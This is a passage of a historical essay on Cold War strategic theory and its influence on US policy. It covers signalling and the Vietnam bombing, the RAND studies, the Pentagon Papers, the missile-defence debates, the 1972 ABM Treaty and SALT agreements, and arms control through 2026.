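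Rosen collects many examples of the language of signals in the Pentagon's records. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, complained that officials were thinking too much about damage to the North and "not enough to the signal we wish to send". The department recommended sending twelve fighters to Thailand partly for their "signalling impacts". When the first Marines were about to land in March 1965, McNaughton tried to replace them with a lighter airborne brigade. The Pentagon's own history infers that he thought the Marines' heavy equipment would suggest that the Americans meant to stay.

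The sustained bombing, called Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965. Johnson approved targets from Washington and extended the list gradually, partly because he feared that China would enter the war as it had in Korea. He stopped the bombing for five days in May. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper, 2017) repeats an official's recollection that Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. North Vietnam kept sending men and supplies south, and by the time Johnson ended the campaign in November 1968, more than half a million American troops were in South Vietnam.

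### The Sigma games

Officials had some warning that bombing North Vietnam might not work. From 1962 to 1967 the Joint Staff ran a series of war games called Sigma, using a format based on political games that RAND had developed in the 1950s. Teams of officials played the United States and its opponents while a control group decided the results of their moves. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. As early as 1962, the players on the communist side explained that they had aimed to win even if it took years, while the Americans seemed to aim at not losing. In 1964 the game's director wrote that the North could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids.

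George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Rusk that year why the government was considering an air campaign that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. General LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and McNamara all rejected the results. LeMay's side complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. That was a fair criticism of the method, since the failure of bombing in the games was the control group's judgment. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached Johnson.

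Other forecasts besides the games also raised doubts. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press report, describes an interagency study that tested whether threatening North Vietnam's industry would make Hanoi stop supporting the guerrillas. The officials who took part doubted from the start that it would. The intelligence agencies also expected that a limited campaign might reduce this support but would not end it.

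### Why the pressure failed

Daniel Ellsberg was well placed to explain the failure. He had written about coercion at RAND in the 1950s and had worked for McNaughton in 1964 and 1965. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, compared the bombing with the Cuban missile crisis, which several of the same officials had managed two years earlier. He used an idea from his own early work, the "critical risk", which is the greatest chance of punishment that an opponent would accept instead of giving in. If defiance costs nothing when the threat turns out to be a bluff, the critical risk is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from punishment. The figures here are invented:

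| Choice | Loss from giving in | Loss from punishment | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union removes missiles from Cuba | 10 | 100 | 10 per cent |
| North Vietnam abandons the South, under threat of all-out attack | 70 | 100 | 70 per cent |
| North Vietnam abandons the South, under threat of limited bombing | 70 | 40 | none |

In the first row, a one-in-five chance of attack is enough to make the Soviet Union withdraw. In the last row, North Vietnam is better off being bombed than giving in, so even a completely believable threat would fail.

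Ellsberg thought the real cases, Cuba and Vietnam, differed in this way and in others. Khrushchev could order the missiles home without endangering his state, and the United States could have destroyed them if he refused. American bombers could punish North Vietnam but could not remove its people from the South. Americans overwhelmingly supported Kennedy on Cuba, while Johnson had just won an election by promising restraint in Asia. Hanoi's leaders could see how hard it would be for him to sustain a long war.

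American officials never made their demands precise. They had private lists, which included withdrawing northern cadres and ending radio contact with the Viet Cong, but they did not agree on which demands to insist on. Some did not want to commit to terms they might later have to compromise on. According to Ellsberg, the squeeze-and-talk option attracted support partly because it left open what the talk would be about.

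### What Schelling advised

Sent claims that Schelling had a "crucial role" in formulating the strategy of punitive bombing. The journalist Fred Kaplan has written that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964. The strategy certainly resembles the "limited or graduated reprisals" that Schelling had discussed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which would put pressure on the Soviet Union by inflicting pain on civilians and threatening more. In August 1964, the United States launched air strikes after Johnson accused North Vietnamese boats of attacking American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf. Schelling praised the strikes in 1966 as an expressive form of diplomacy.

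The one detailed account of Schelling's advice suggests otherwise. Kaplan describes a conversation in which McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand of North Vietnam and how bombing could secure it. They needed to find something that Hanoi could stop doing, that Americans could see had stopped, and that Hanoi could not simply resume once the bombing ended. After more than an hour they had thought of nothing. Schelling also said that if a bombing campaign had not worked within three weeks, it never would. McNaughton died in a plane crash in 1967, so the story presumably comes from Schelling, who had reason to remember it this way. In May 1970 Schelling led a group of Harvard professors to Washington to tell Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, that they opposed the invasion of Cambodia.

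Ellsberg thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had consciously applied Schelling's or Kahn's theories. Taylor and Rostow had been proposing pressure on North Vietnam since 1961, and McNamara had defended the blockade of Cuba as limited pressure that the government could increase as needed. Ellsberg thought the theorists had put into general terms what people in their circle already believed. He still considered the bombing a fair test of the theory, and thought the theory had failed. Its models described two rational leaders exchanging clear messages and left out bureaucracies, public opinion and ignorance of the enemy.

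Rosen blames the theory for more. He shows that in 1961 and 1962 officials wrote detailed memoranda about patrols, air strikes and village security. By 1964, when the risks were rising and they had no good military option, they were writing about signals. They sent the first ground troops without deciding what the troops were for. But Rosen also thinks officials found the language of signalling convenient, because signalling required little of them and let Johnson put off deciding whether to fight or leave.

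The evidence better supports the view that officials used Schelling's theory selectively than that it directly caused the bombing. They adopted graduated pressure, which suited a president who wanted neither a large war nor a defeat, but neglected the clear demand and deadline that the theory also called for. Johnson would probably have bombed in stages even without Schelling's work, because the Joint Chiefs' alternative risked war with China. The theory gave officials a respectable reason to expect results from attacks that, by their own estimates, could not stop the North from supporting the war.

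### Interviews with the Viet Cong

In 1964 McNaughton's office wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and why they fought, and two RAND consultants, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, went to Saigon to find out. RAND's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* drew on 145 interviews with prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December. By the end of 1968 RAND's teams had conducted about 2,400 interviews.

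Zasloff and Donnell described the Viet Cong as disciplined, committed people who saw themselves as continuing the fight against the French. Leon Gouré, a specialist in Soviet civil defence, took over the study at the turn of the year and was more hopeful. He reported that air strikes and shelling were wearing down the guerrillas' morale, and that many villagers blamed the Viet Cong for bringing the attacks on them. Senior officials, including McNamara, heard his briefings, and the Air Force liked his message. Johnson had already begun the bombing, so Gouré's work could not have caused it, but it encouraged people who wanted to continue.

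The sample was likely to overrepresent disheartened guerrillas. If 100 of 1,000 guerrillas had lost heart, and one in ten of these defected or was captured, compared with one in a hundred of the rest, an interviewer would meet 10 disheartened men and 9 determined ones. He might conclude that half the enemy was ready to quit, when the true share was a tenth. Defectors also had reason to please the people questioning them. The sampling bias makes the first team's findings more impressive, because Zasloff and Donnell found strong commitment even among men who had defected or been captured.

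Konrad Kellen, who had analysed German morale in the Second World War, read the transcripts and concluded that Gouré was wrong and that bombing would not break the Viet Cong. Mai Elliott, a Vietnamese interviewer on the project who later wrote its history, recorded Kellen's recollections. In *Saigon, 1965*, Gladwell plays an extract in which Kellen says he quickly felt that Gouré was "extremely partisan" for the South. RAND thus had both readings of the same interviews, and for the first two years the Pentagon listened mainly to the optimistic one. In October 1969 Kellen, Ellsberg and four RAND colleagues published a letter calling on the United States to withdraw within a year.

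### The Pentagon Papers

Most of the documents that show how officials talked about signals became public because of Ellsberg. In June 1967 McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Schelling's former co-author Morton Halperin supervised it from McNaughton's old office, and Leslie Gelb directed a staff that for a time included Ellsberg. They produced 47 volumes, about 7,000 pages in total, and one set went to RAND.

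Ellsberg read it there in 1969 and concluded that successive presidents had enlarged the war knowing they were unlikely to win it. That October he began copying the volumes at night with Anthony Russo, a former RAND analyst who had interviewed prisoners and signed one of Gouré's reports. He offered them to several senators, who would not release them, and then to the *New York Times*, which began publishing them on 13 June 1971. The Nixon administration obtained a court order to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it could resume. A judge dismissed the criminal charges against Ellsberg and Russo in 1973, after learning that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

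The Defense Department put the Air Force in charge of RAND's classified documents. Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber base study and had been RAND's president since 1967, had let his friend Ellsberg see the Pentagon Papers. Rowen resigned within months of their publication.

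## Missile defence and the 1972 agreements

In December 1966, the Joint Chiefs asked President Johnson to start building a defence against Soviet missiles. Two years earlier the Soviet Union had paraded what looked like an interceptor, and it was now installing a system around Moscow. McNamara opposed the request. Kent's study had given him good reason to think that the Soviet Union could overcome such a defence for less than the United States would spend building it. He had also come to accept the argument that defending American cities could make war more likely, even if the defence worked.

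### Why defending cities might be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and launches interceptor missiles to destroy them. In the 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and that a first strike by either would leave the other with 100. One country then builds 80 interceptors, each certain to stop one warhead.

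| Who strikes first | Warheads fired at the defended country | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The undefended country | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| The defended country | 100, in retaliation | 80 | 20 |

Eighty interceptors give a country almost no protection if it waits to be attacked, but they can stop most of the retaliation if it attacks first. The undefended country may therefore suspect its rival of planning a first strike, and in a crisis it has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles. It can also build more missiles. If only one in ten would survive a first strike, it now needs 1,800 missiles instead of 1,000 to land 100 warheads in retaliation, because 80 of the 180 survivors would be intercepted. The 800 additional missiles also threaten the defended country's forces.

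Real interceptors often miss, but a cautious planner on the other side has to allow for the chance that they work. The example also assumes that 20 warheads on 20 cities would not deter an attack. Wohlstetter had made the same doubtful assumption in the 1950s, when he argued that vulnerable bombers created a danger of war.

By the same theory, interceptors that protect missile silos should have the opposite effect and make both sides calmer. They help their owner only if an enemy attacks the silos, and they preserve more missiles for retaliation. In practice, a radar that can guide interceptors for a missile field may also be able to help defend a city, and the other side may not believe its owner's account of its purpose.

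Many officers found this theory perverse because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not protect its own people even if it could. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's remark that most of the "brass" thought the theory "odd".

### From the science advisers to Kosygin

Jerome Wiesner had reached part of this conclusion in 1957, when he directed the staff of a presidential study of civil defence. He became convinced that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort. In 1964 he and Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, argued in *Scientific American* that both countries were losing security as they gained military power, and that technology could not solve this problem. Paul Nitze, then secretary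 of the Navy, called the article "outrageous, an incitement". In January 1967 McNamara brought York, Wiesner and other past and present science advisers to the White House, where they told Johnson that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work and that he should not build one.

American scientists also tried the argument on Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty led a smaller Soviet-American group that met for ten years from 1965. These scientists had no authority to negotiate, but some of the Soviet members could report to people who did.

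The Soviets were an unpromising audience for American ideas about arms control. RAND's specialists on the Soviet Union had concluded in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control, and most Soviet scientists still thought missile defence was plainly a good thing.

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Over lunch, Johnson asked Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, to explain the American position on missile defence. McNamara told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union built a missile defence, the United States would add enough offensive weapons to overcome it, and both countries would be worse off. As McNamara remembered it, Kosygin grew angry and answered that defence was moral and offence immoral. Kosygin also had a practical reason to be suspicious, because the United States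 had about twice as many ICBMs at the time and was advising the Soviet Union not to defend itself against them.

McNamara failed to prevent a missile defence at home either. In a speech in San Francisco that September, he spent most of his time explaining why a defence against the Soviet Union would only set off what he called an "action-reaction phenomenon". Near the end he announced a light defence against China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in June. The system, Sentinel, would have 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Johnson faced an election, and the Republicans were preparing to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

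### Interceptors near the suburbs

When the Army began looking for Sentinel sites close to large cities, residents of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other places learned that nuclear weapons might be based near their homes. Few of them had been following the theory of stability. Time's *The ABM*, a report from the height of the argument, describes the fear that interceptors might explode in the ground. David Inglis, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, thought the danger deserved serious consideration, while Hans Bethe, one of Sentinel's best-known critics, was not worried about it. Moving the sites away from populated areas would have calmed the opposition, but the short-range interceptors could not then have protected the cities.

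In March 1969 Nixon abandoned the plan to defend cities and replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components but would begin by defending Minuteman silos. Under the theory of stability, defending missiles was preferable to defending cities, and the debate shifted to whether Minuteman needed protection.

### Wohlstetter and the Safeguard calculations

Wohlstetter, who by then taught at the University of Chicago, testified for Safeguard before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 April 1969. Zarate and Sokolski reprint his statement and the supplement he sent a month later. His case followed from a prediction he and Hoffman had made in 1954, that concrete would protect a striking force from ICBMs only until the end of the 1960s because the missiles would become more accurate.

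Accuracy matters far more than the size of the bomb. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its power, so a bomb ten times as powerful reaches a little over twice as far. An attacker can get the same result by landing the original bomb at half the distance. By Wohlstetter's figures, a 5-megaton warhead has about an 80 per cent chance of destroying a fairly weak silo if half of the attacker's warheads fall within half a nautical mile of the target, and a more than 99 per cent chance if half fall within a quarter of a mile.

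He assumed that by 1976 or 1977 the Soviet Union might have 500 of its large SS-9 missiles, each carrying three such warheads with the accuracy of the newest American ones. In that case only about 5 per cent of the thousand Minutemen would survive an attack. George Rathjens, an arms-control specialist at MIT, had told the Senate that a quarter would survive, and the physicist Ralph Lapp, whom the newspapers described as an adviser to Safeguard's opponents in the Senate, had put the figure at about three-quarters. Their assumptions, as Wohlstetter reported them, were as follows:

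| | Lapp | Rathjens | Wohlstetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-9 missiles | 333, with a quarter held back | 500 | 500 |
| Warheads on each | 3 of 5 megatons | 4 of 1 megaton | 3 of 5 megatons |
| Tactics | Two warheads at each silo attacked | No replacement of failed missiles | Replacement of many failed missiles |
| Minutemen surviving | 76 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 per cent |

Wohlstetter had compared notes with Rathjens and could identify where their calculations differed. Rathjens had misread a public chart and so assumed that the silos were two-thirds stronger than the official estimate. Correcting this and using the larger warheads reduced the share of silos that survived from 25 to 16 per cent. The rest of the difference came from tactics. An invented reliability rate of three-quarters illustrates this, assuming that each working warhead destroys its silo. An attacker who fires all 1,500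 Soviet warheads without knowing which have failed can aim two at each of 500 silos and one at each of the other 500, and about 156 silos will survive. If he could see every failure in time to send a replacement, his 1,125 working warheads would be more than enough to destroy all 1,000 silos. Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could replace many of its failures but not all.

Lapp's figure was much easier to criticise. He had kept a quarter of the SS-9s in reserve, although the Soviet Union had many other missiles it could hold back, and aimed two warheads at each silo when one was almost certain to destroy it. As Kent had told the general who wanted two warheads for every Soviet silo, the second then adds very little and could destroy a different silo instead.

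Wohlstetter also noticed that Safeguard's opponents credited China with decoys that had taken the United States a dozen years to develop, although China had not yet deployed an ICBM. The same opponents doubted that the Soviet Union could do by 1977 what American engineers could already do.

In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for this kind of analysis, judged the dispute at Wohlstetter's request. Its committee found the opponents' calculations often misleading or wrong and found little fault with Wohlstetter's. It took no position on whether the country should build Safeguard. Three of the opponents, Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, had declined to take part, and some of the society's leaders thought it should not act as a court.

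The verdict settled less than it seemed to, because Wohlstetter's result, though his arithmetic was better, depended heavily on an intelligence estimate of how accurate a future missile would be. By his own account, a 250-foot improvement in accuracy would have let 400 SS-9s destroy as many silos as 500, and a missile somewhat less accurate than he assumed would have spared many more silos. The SS-9 never carried several accurately aimed warheads, though its successor, the SS-18, did from the mid-1970s. In April 1972 the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* argued that the administration's own facts showed the threat to the American deterrent receding or vanishing. The federation was not neutral, since Wohlstetter had criticised its calculations too.

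Wohlstetter's opponents had better arguments against Safeguard than their calculations. The system relied on a few large radars that were easier to destroy than the silos they protected. If the Soviet Union could build the force Wohlstetter feared, it could build a slightly larger one and exhaust the interceptors. Even if every Minuteman were lost, the submarines at sea could still destroy the Soviet Union's cities. Wohlstetter replied that the country should keep each of its main forces able to survive, because each had different weaknesses, and that paying for a thousand missiles to have a few left was a poor bargain. He had a strong argument against some opponents' suggestion that Minuteman be launched as soon as radar detected an attack, because this would have made accidental war more likely. RAND's fail-safe rule was meant to reduce that danger.

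Both sides accepted that the United States needed a force able to survive an attack. They disagreed about how soon Minuteman would become vulnerable, whether the particular equipment would help, and how the Soviet Union would interpret it. The theory did not address most of these questions, and people who had helped to create it were on both sides. Herman Kahn supported missile defence, as did Donald Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control. Wiesner, who had chaired its editorial board, was among the leading opponents. Kahn complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence were against him.

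In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the programme survived.

### Bethe and Garwin

The scientists had public authority partly because people believed they were independent of those who built weapons. *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, recounts how officials misrepresented the confidential advice they had received on Sentinel and Safeguard. Scientists who had given such advice could correct the record only by speaking out, and those who did looked like dissenters with nothing to gain.

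Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, and Richard Garwin of IBM, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, were the most prominent examples. In March 1968 they explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other simple devices could defeat a system like Sentinel. Benjamin Wilson, the historian who traced Schelling's model to Keynesian economics, gives a less flattering account in his book *Strange Stability*. According to Matias (2026), whose review of the book has the same title, the two men first submitted a draft supporting the system, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Wilson also writes that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

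In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson extends the charge to Cold War arms controllers generally. He says they represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and that what they "always argued for was more research and development". On this view, a scientist could oppose deploying a weapon without threatening any laboratory's work.

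Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, disputes much of this. He finds no sign that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. He also points to a letter Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, in which Garwin attacked Safeguard and said openly that he had contributed to the concepts behind it. Wilson uses a government panel's 1965 report as evidence that scientific advisers supported missile defence work, but the panel also warned that deployment might leave the United States worse off in the long run. Bernstein notes that even the published article left room for a light defence of something like a missile site, so the change from the draft may have been smaller than Wilson suggests.

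Bernstein's reply defends Garwin better than it defends Bethe. He does not deny that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, but asks why anyone should assume that they shaped Bethe's views. Garwin was hardly an outsider either, since his employer, IBM, sold the military a great many computers. But Garwin's letter was about his work for the government, and admitting to that is different from disclosing private income. Researchers cannot settle the question of the draft because the government has closed Bethe's papers to them for security reasons. The technical argument about decoys does not depend on who was paying either man.

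### What the agreements limited

American and Soviet negotiators began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow.

The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, prohibited either country from defending its whole territory. Each could have one site around its capital and another at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned testing or deploying interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each country would use its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

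The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at roughly what the two countries had or were building:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads on each missile | no limit | no limit |
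| Accuracy | no limit | no limit |

The Soviet Union got higher missile limits because the United States was ahead in bombers and multiple warheads. The negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads in 1970, but the Americans asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which they had little reason to expect Moscow to accept. The Soviet Union proposed banning production but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side pressed hard for a compromise.

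Over the next few years the United States completed a force of 550 Minutemen with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. The gap in the agreement allowed these 1,046 missiles to carry some 6,600 warheads without exceeding any limit. The American total, including bombs on aircraft, rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 at the start of 1979, and the Soviet total from about 2,500 to about 5,000. Multiple warheads also weakened Schelling's case for large, equal forces more than any other weapon did.

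The treaty limited missile defences but not missiles with multiple warheads, which were partly a response to the prospect of such defences. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, an obituary in Peace Magazine, von Hippel writes that the United States had deployed multiple warheads because it feared that the Soviet Union would build defences. When the two governments ruled out those defences, the new missiles were already entering service, and no one proposed withdrawing them.

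### An expert community and its rivals

Adler regards the ABM Treaty as the work of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy they want governments to adopt. American arms controllers developed the theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union through contacts between scientists and officials. Adler concedes that the community was an alliance of factions, whose divisions had been plain in the argument over Safeguard.

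The treaty's terms are the best evidence for this view. The two countries agreed, with no time limit, to leave their people open to attack, and they banned kinds of interceptor that neither knew how to make. If they had merely found missile defence too expensive, each could have stopped building without a treaty. The Soviet Union accepted these terms five years after Kosygin had taken offence at the American argument against missile defence.

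But the Soviet leaders could want the treaty without believing the theory. Adler lists several other reasons for signing: the American lead in technology, the arrival of multiple warheads, the chance to fix their new equality with the United States in writing, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy. A country that expects to lose a race in defences gains by banning them, whether or not it thinks defences are destabilising. The Soviet Union's own system was also going badly, and it finished only about half the launchers it had planned around Moscow.

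The timing also makes it harder to credit the scientists with changing Soviet policy. Scholars of Soviet doctrine disagree about when Moscow began to consider that a major war might stay non-nuclear, a possibility that made deterring an American attack more useful than trying to survive one. Michael MccGwire dated the change to the end of 1966, and Christopher Bluth to 1964 and 1965. In either case, it began before the Glassboro summit, when the Doty group had hardly started. The meetings may have given Soviet officials terms to describe a decision they were already approaching.

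Nixon was not strongly attached to the idea that defending cities was dangerous. He wanted Safeguard partly as a bargaining chip, and the Senate vote had shown him that he might get little if he waited. In 1970 Congress agreed to fund only the defence of missile fields. Von Hippel credits the public, writing that opposition to nuclear interceptors in the suburbs left Nixon "having to negotiate". This seems too strong, since Nixon had moved the sites away from the suburbs before the talks began. But the protests did help turn a routine military programme into one that nearly lost in the Senate, and scientists who opposed the system gave senators arguments they could use in public.

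Adler's explanation therefore accounts better for the treaty's terms than for its existence. Congress and the cost made Nixon willing to give up a nationwide defence, and fear of American technology made the Soviet Union eager for him to do so. The theory gave American negotiators reasons to value a ban on defending cities for its own sake and to tolerate a small defence of missiles. The one American site for such a defence, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975, and Congress decided that autumn to shut it.

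### Competition after the treaty

The treaty should have slowed the building of offensive missiles if each side wanted them mainly to overcome the other's defences, but warhead numbers almost doubled in seven years. Wohlstetter spent much of the 1970s attacking the idea of an arms race driven by action and reaction. In 1969 he had told the Senate that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had been more than twice as high in 1959 as it would be in 1970. Some of the growth in warheads came from multiple-warhead missiles that both countries had ordered before they signed the treaty. But the Soviet build-up of the later 1970s is hard to explain as a response to American defences, because those defences no longer existed.

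Green (2020) builds on Wohlstetter's six hurdles in *The Delicacy of the Nuclear Balance*, a chapter of *The Revolution that Failed*. The book argues that American leaders in the 1970s never fully believed that both sides' ability to retaliate was secure, so they kept looking for advantages. Congress was unwilling to pay for larger forces, so a treaty that froze numbers suited Nixon, who could compete in accuracy, multiple warheads and the tracking of Soviet submarines, where the United States was ahead. Green dates the renewed competition from 1969, the year the talks began, and says it peaked under President Carter.

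This fits what the Interim Agreement left unrestricted, and it helps explain why Schlesinger could introduce limited counterforce options within two years of the signing. It fits the ABM Treaty less well, because a government set on escaping mutual vulnerability made a large concession when it agreed to leave its cities undefended, even if Congress would not have paid to defend them.

Schelling thought that the negotiators had forgotten the purpose of arms control. In March 1969 he had told a House subcommittee that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces was now the main criterion for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union, as it already was for choosing weapons. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), he treated the ABM Treaty as the high point of fifteen years' work and what followed as a decline. He argued that negotiators had come to care much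 more about matching numbers in each category of weapon than about whether a weapon could survive an attack or tempted its owner to fire first. The Senate had encouraged this in 1972 by asking that any future treaty give the two countries equal limits. The second SALT treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979 and the Senate never approved, would have allowed each side up to 1,320 missiles and bombers with multiple warheads or cruise missiles.

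Schelling was right about the direction of the talks, but his division between a good treaty and bad successors is a little too simple, because the numerical freeze on launchers was signed in Moscow on the same day as the ABM Treaty.

### The end of the treaties

Later agreements did reduce the arsenals. The START treaty of 1991 limited each country to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. A second treaty in 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the most dangerous kind by Schelling's standard.

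In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty to build a defence against countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the 1993 treaty, which had never come into force. The United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Vladimir Putin nevertheless presented new long-range weapons in 2018 as Russia's answer to American defences. The theory predicts this sort of reaction, though Putin also had domestic reasons for showing them off.

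New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed ceiling on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep observing the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, the kind of unwritten restraint Schelling had favoured. Those six months passed without a replacement for New START. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started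 ‘Yesterday’*).

President Trump has revived the idea of defending the whole country with a plan called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had prohibited. In the title of their paper, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) make the same objection that McNamara made to Kosygin.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks. A three-sided limit is difficult partly because China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A common ceiling would either let China expand its arsenal several times over or require the other two to give up most of theirs. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'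 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

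## What the strategists' influence depended on

The theory of stability did more to shape the terms of the 1972 treaty than to bring it about. The analysts' influence was similarly mixed in the six earlier cases. In each, civilian analysts argued for something that the government later did, at least in part, but officials also had other reasons for doing it. The last column of the table rates the evidence that the analysts caused the change, regardless of the idea's merits.

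| Idea | Sponsor | Who gained | Route into policy | What changed | What did not | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers that can survive an attack | Air Force, through RAND | SAC | Briefings to the Air Staff from 1953 | Bombers based at home, a third of them on alert | No bomber shelters | Moderate |
| Stability | Schelling's own time, then RAND and Harvard | Arms controllers; services with well-hidden missiles | Articles, books and colleagues | The vocabulary of strategy and of arms talks | Accurate missiles with several warheads went ahead | Strong for the vocabulary, weak for the forces |
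| Precautions against accidental war | Air Force; weapons laboratories; Harvard | SAC (recall rule); Kennedy and Congress (locks); both governments (hotline) | RAND reports, the science adviser, magazine articles | Recall rule, locks in Europe, hotline | The 1962 order left out SAC's missiles | Fairly strong for the recall rule, indirect for the locks, weak for the hotline |
| Arms control as part of strategy | Science advisers, universities, a private foundation | The same advisers and universities | Geneva delegation, *Daedalus*, Kennedy's appointees | A permanent agency and sustained study | The law still required formal agreements | Moderate, with a small share for RAND |
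| Counterforce with cities spared | Air Force, then McNamara | Air Force, in its rivalry with the Navy | A briefing in February 1961 and RAND staff in the Pentagon | Options in the war plan | SAC kept control of targeting | Strongest of the seven |
| Limited war | Mostly universities | Army; Kennedy | Taylor, Enthoven's staff, McNaughton | Larger conventional forces, a new NATO strategy | NATO still threatened first use | Moderate for NATO, weak for the bombing of Vietnam |
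| Limits on missile defence | Science advisers and universities | Nixon and the Soviet leaders | McNamara, Senate testimony, meetings with Soviet scientists | The ABM Treaty | Accuracy and multiple warheads | Moderate for the terms, weak for the decision to sign |

The list overstates the analysts' success because it includes only ideas that came near policy. Hounshell complains that historians have told RAND's story largely through the bomber base study, which he likens to describing an elephant from its tail. A fair test of what influence depended on has to include proposals that failed, such as the Percojet, a nuclear-powered bomber that RAND's physicists worked on until refined studies showed that radiation would probably kill the pilots before they reached the target.

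### Sponsors, secrets, publication and allies

RAND's 1956 report on protecting SAC is close to a controlled experiment on how the Air Force's interests affected which advice it took, because one team proposed about fifty measures to it at the same time. The Air Force adopted the recall rule, which let SAC's commander launch sooner, but rejected the shelters, which were expensive and most useful to a force that expected to be hit first.

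The Air Force's desire for a larger budget does not explain every idea it refused. Its pilots hated Paxson's enormous fleet of old-fashioned bombers, even though the fleet would have suited a service seeking more money. Commanders seem to have cared at least as much about how an idea affected their freedom and the weapons they already wanted as about its cost. The sponsor's wishes also mattered less when someone above the sponsor made the decision. Kennedy, for example, bought locks for nuclear weapons even though the services were wary of them.

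Access to secrets mattered most for proposals about particular equipment. In February 1954 Bruno Augenstein, of RAND's electronics department, wrote a top-secret report on the intercontinental missile. Early missiles were too inaccurate to deliver an atomic bomb effectively, but Augenstein's clearance had let him see data suggesting that the hydrogen bomb would be more powerful and more compact than expected. A missile with a hydrogen bomb could miss badly and still destroy its target. According to Hounshell, the report was important in the proceedings of the Teapot Committee, which recommended developing the missile at once.

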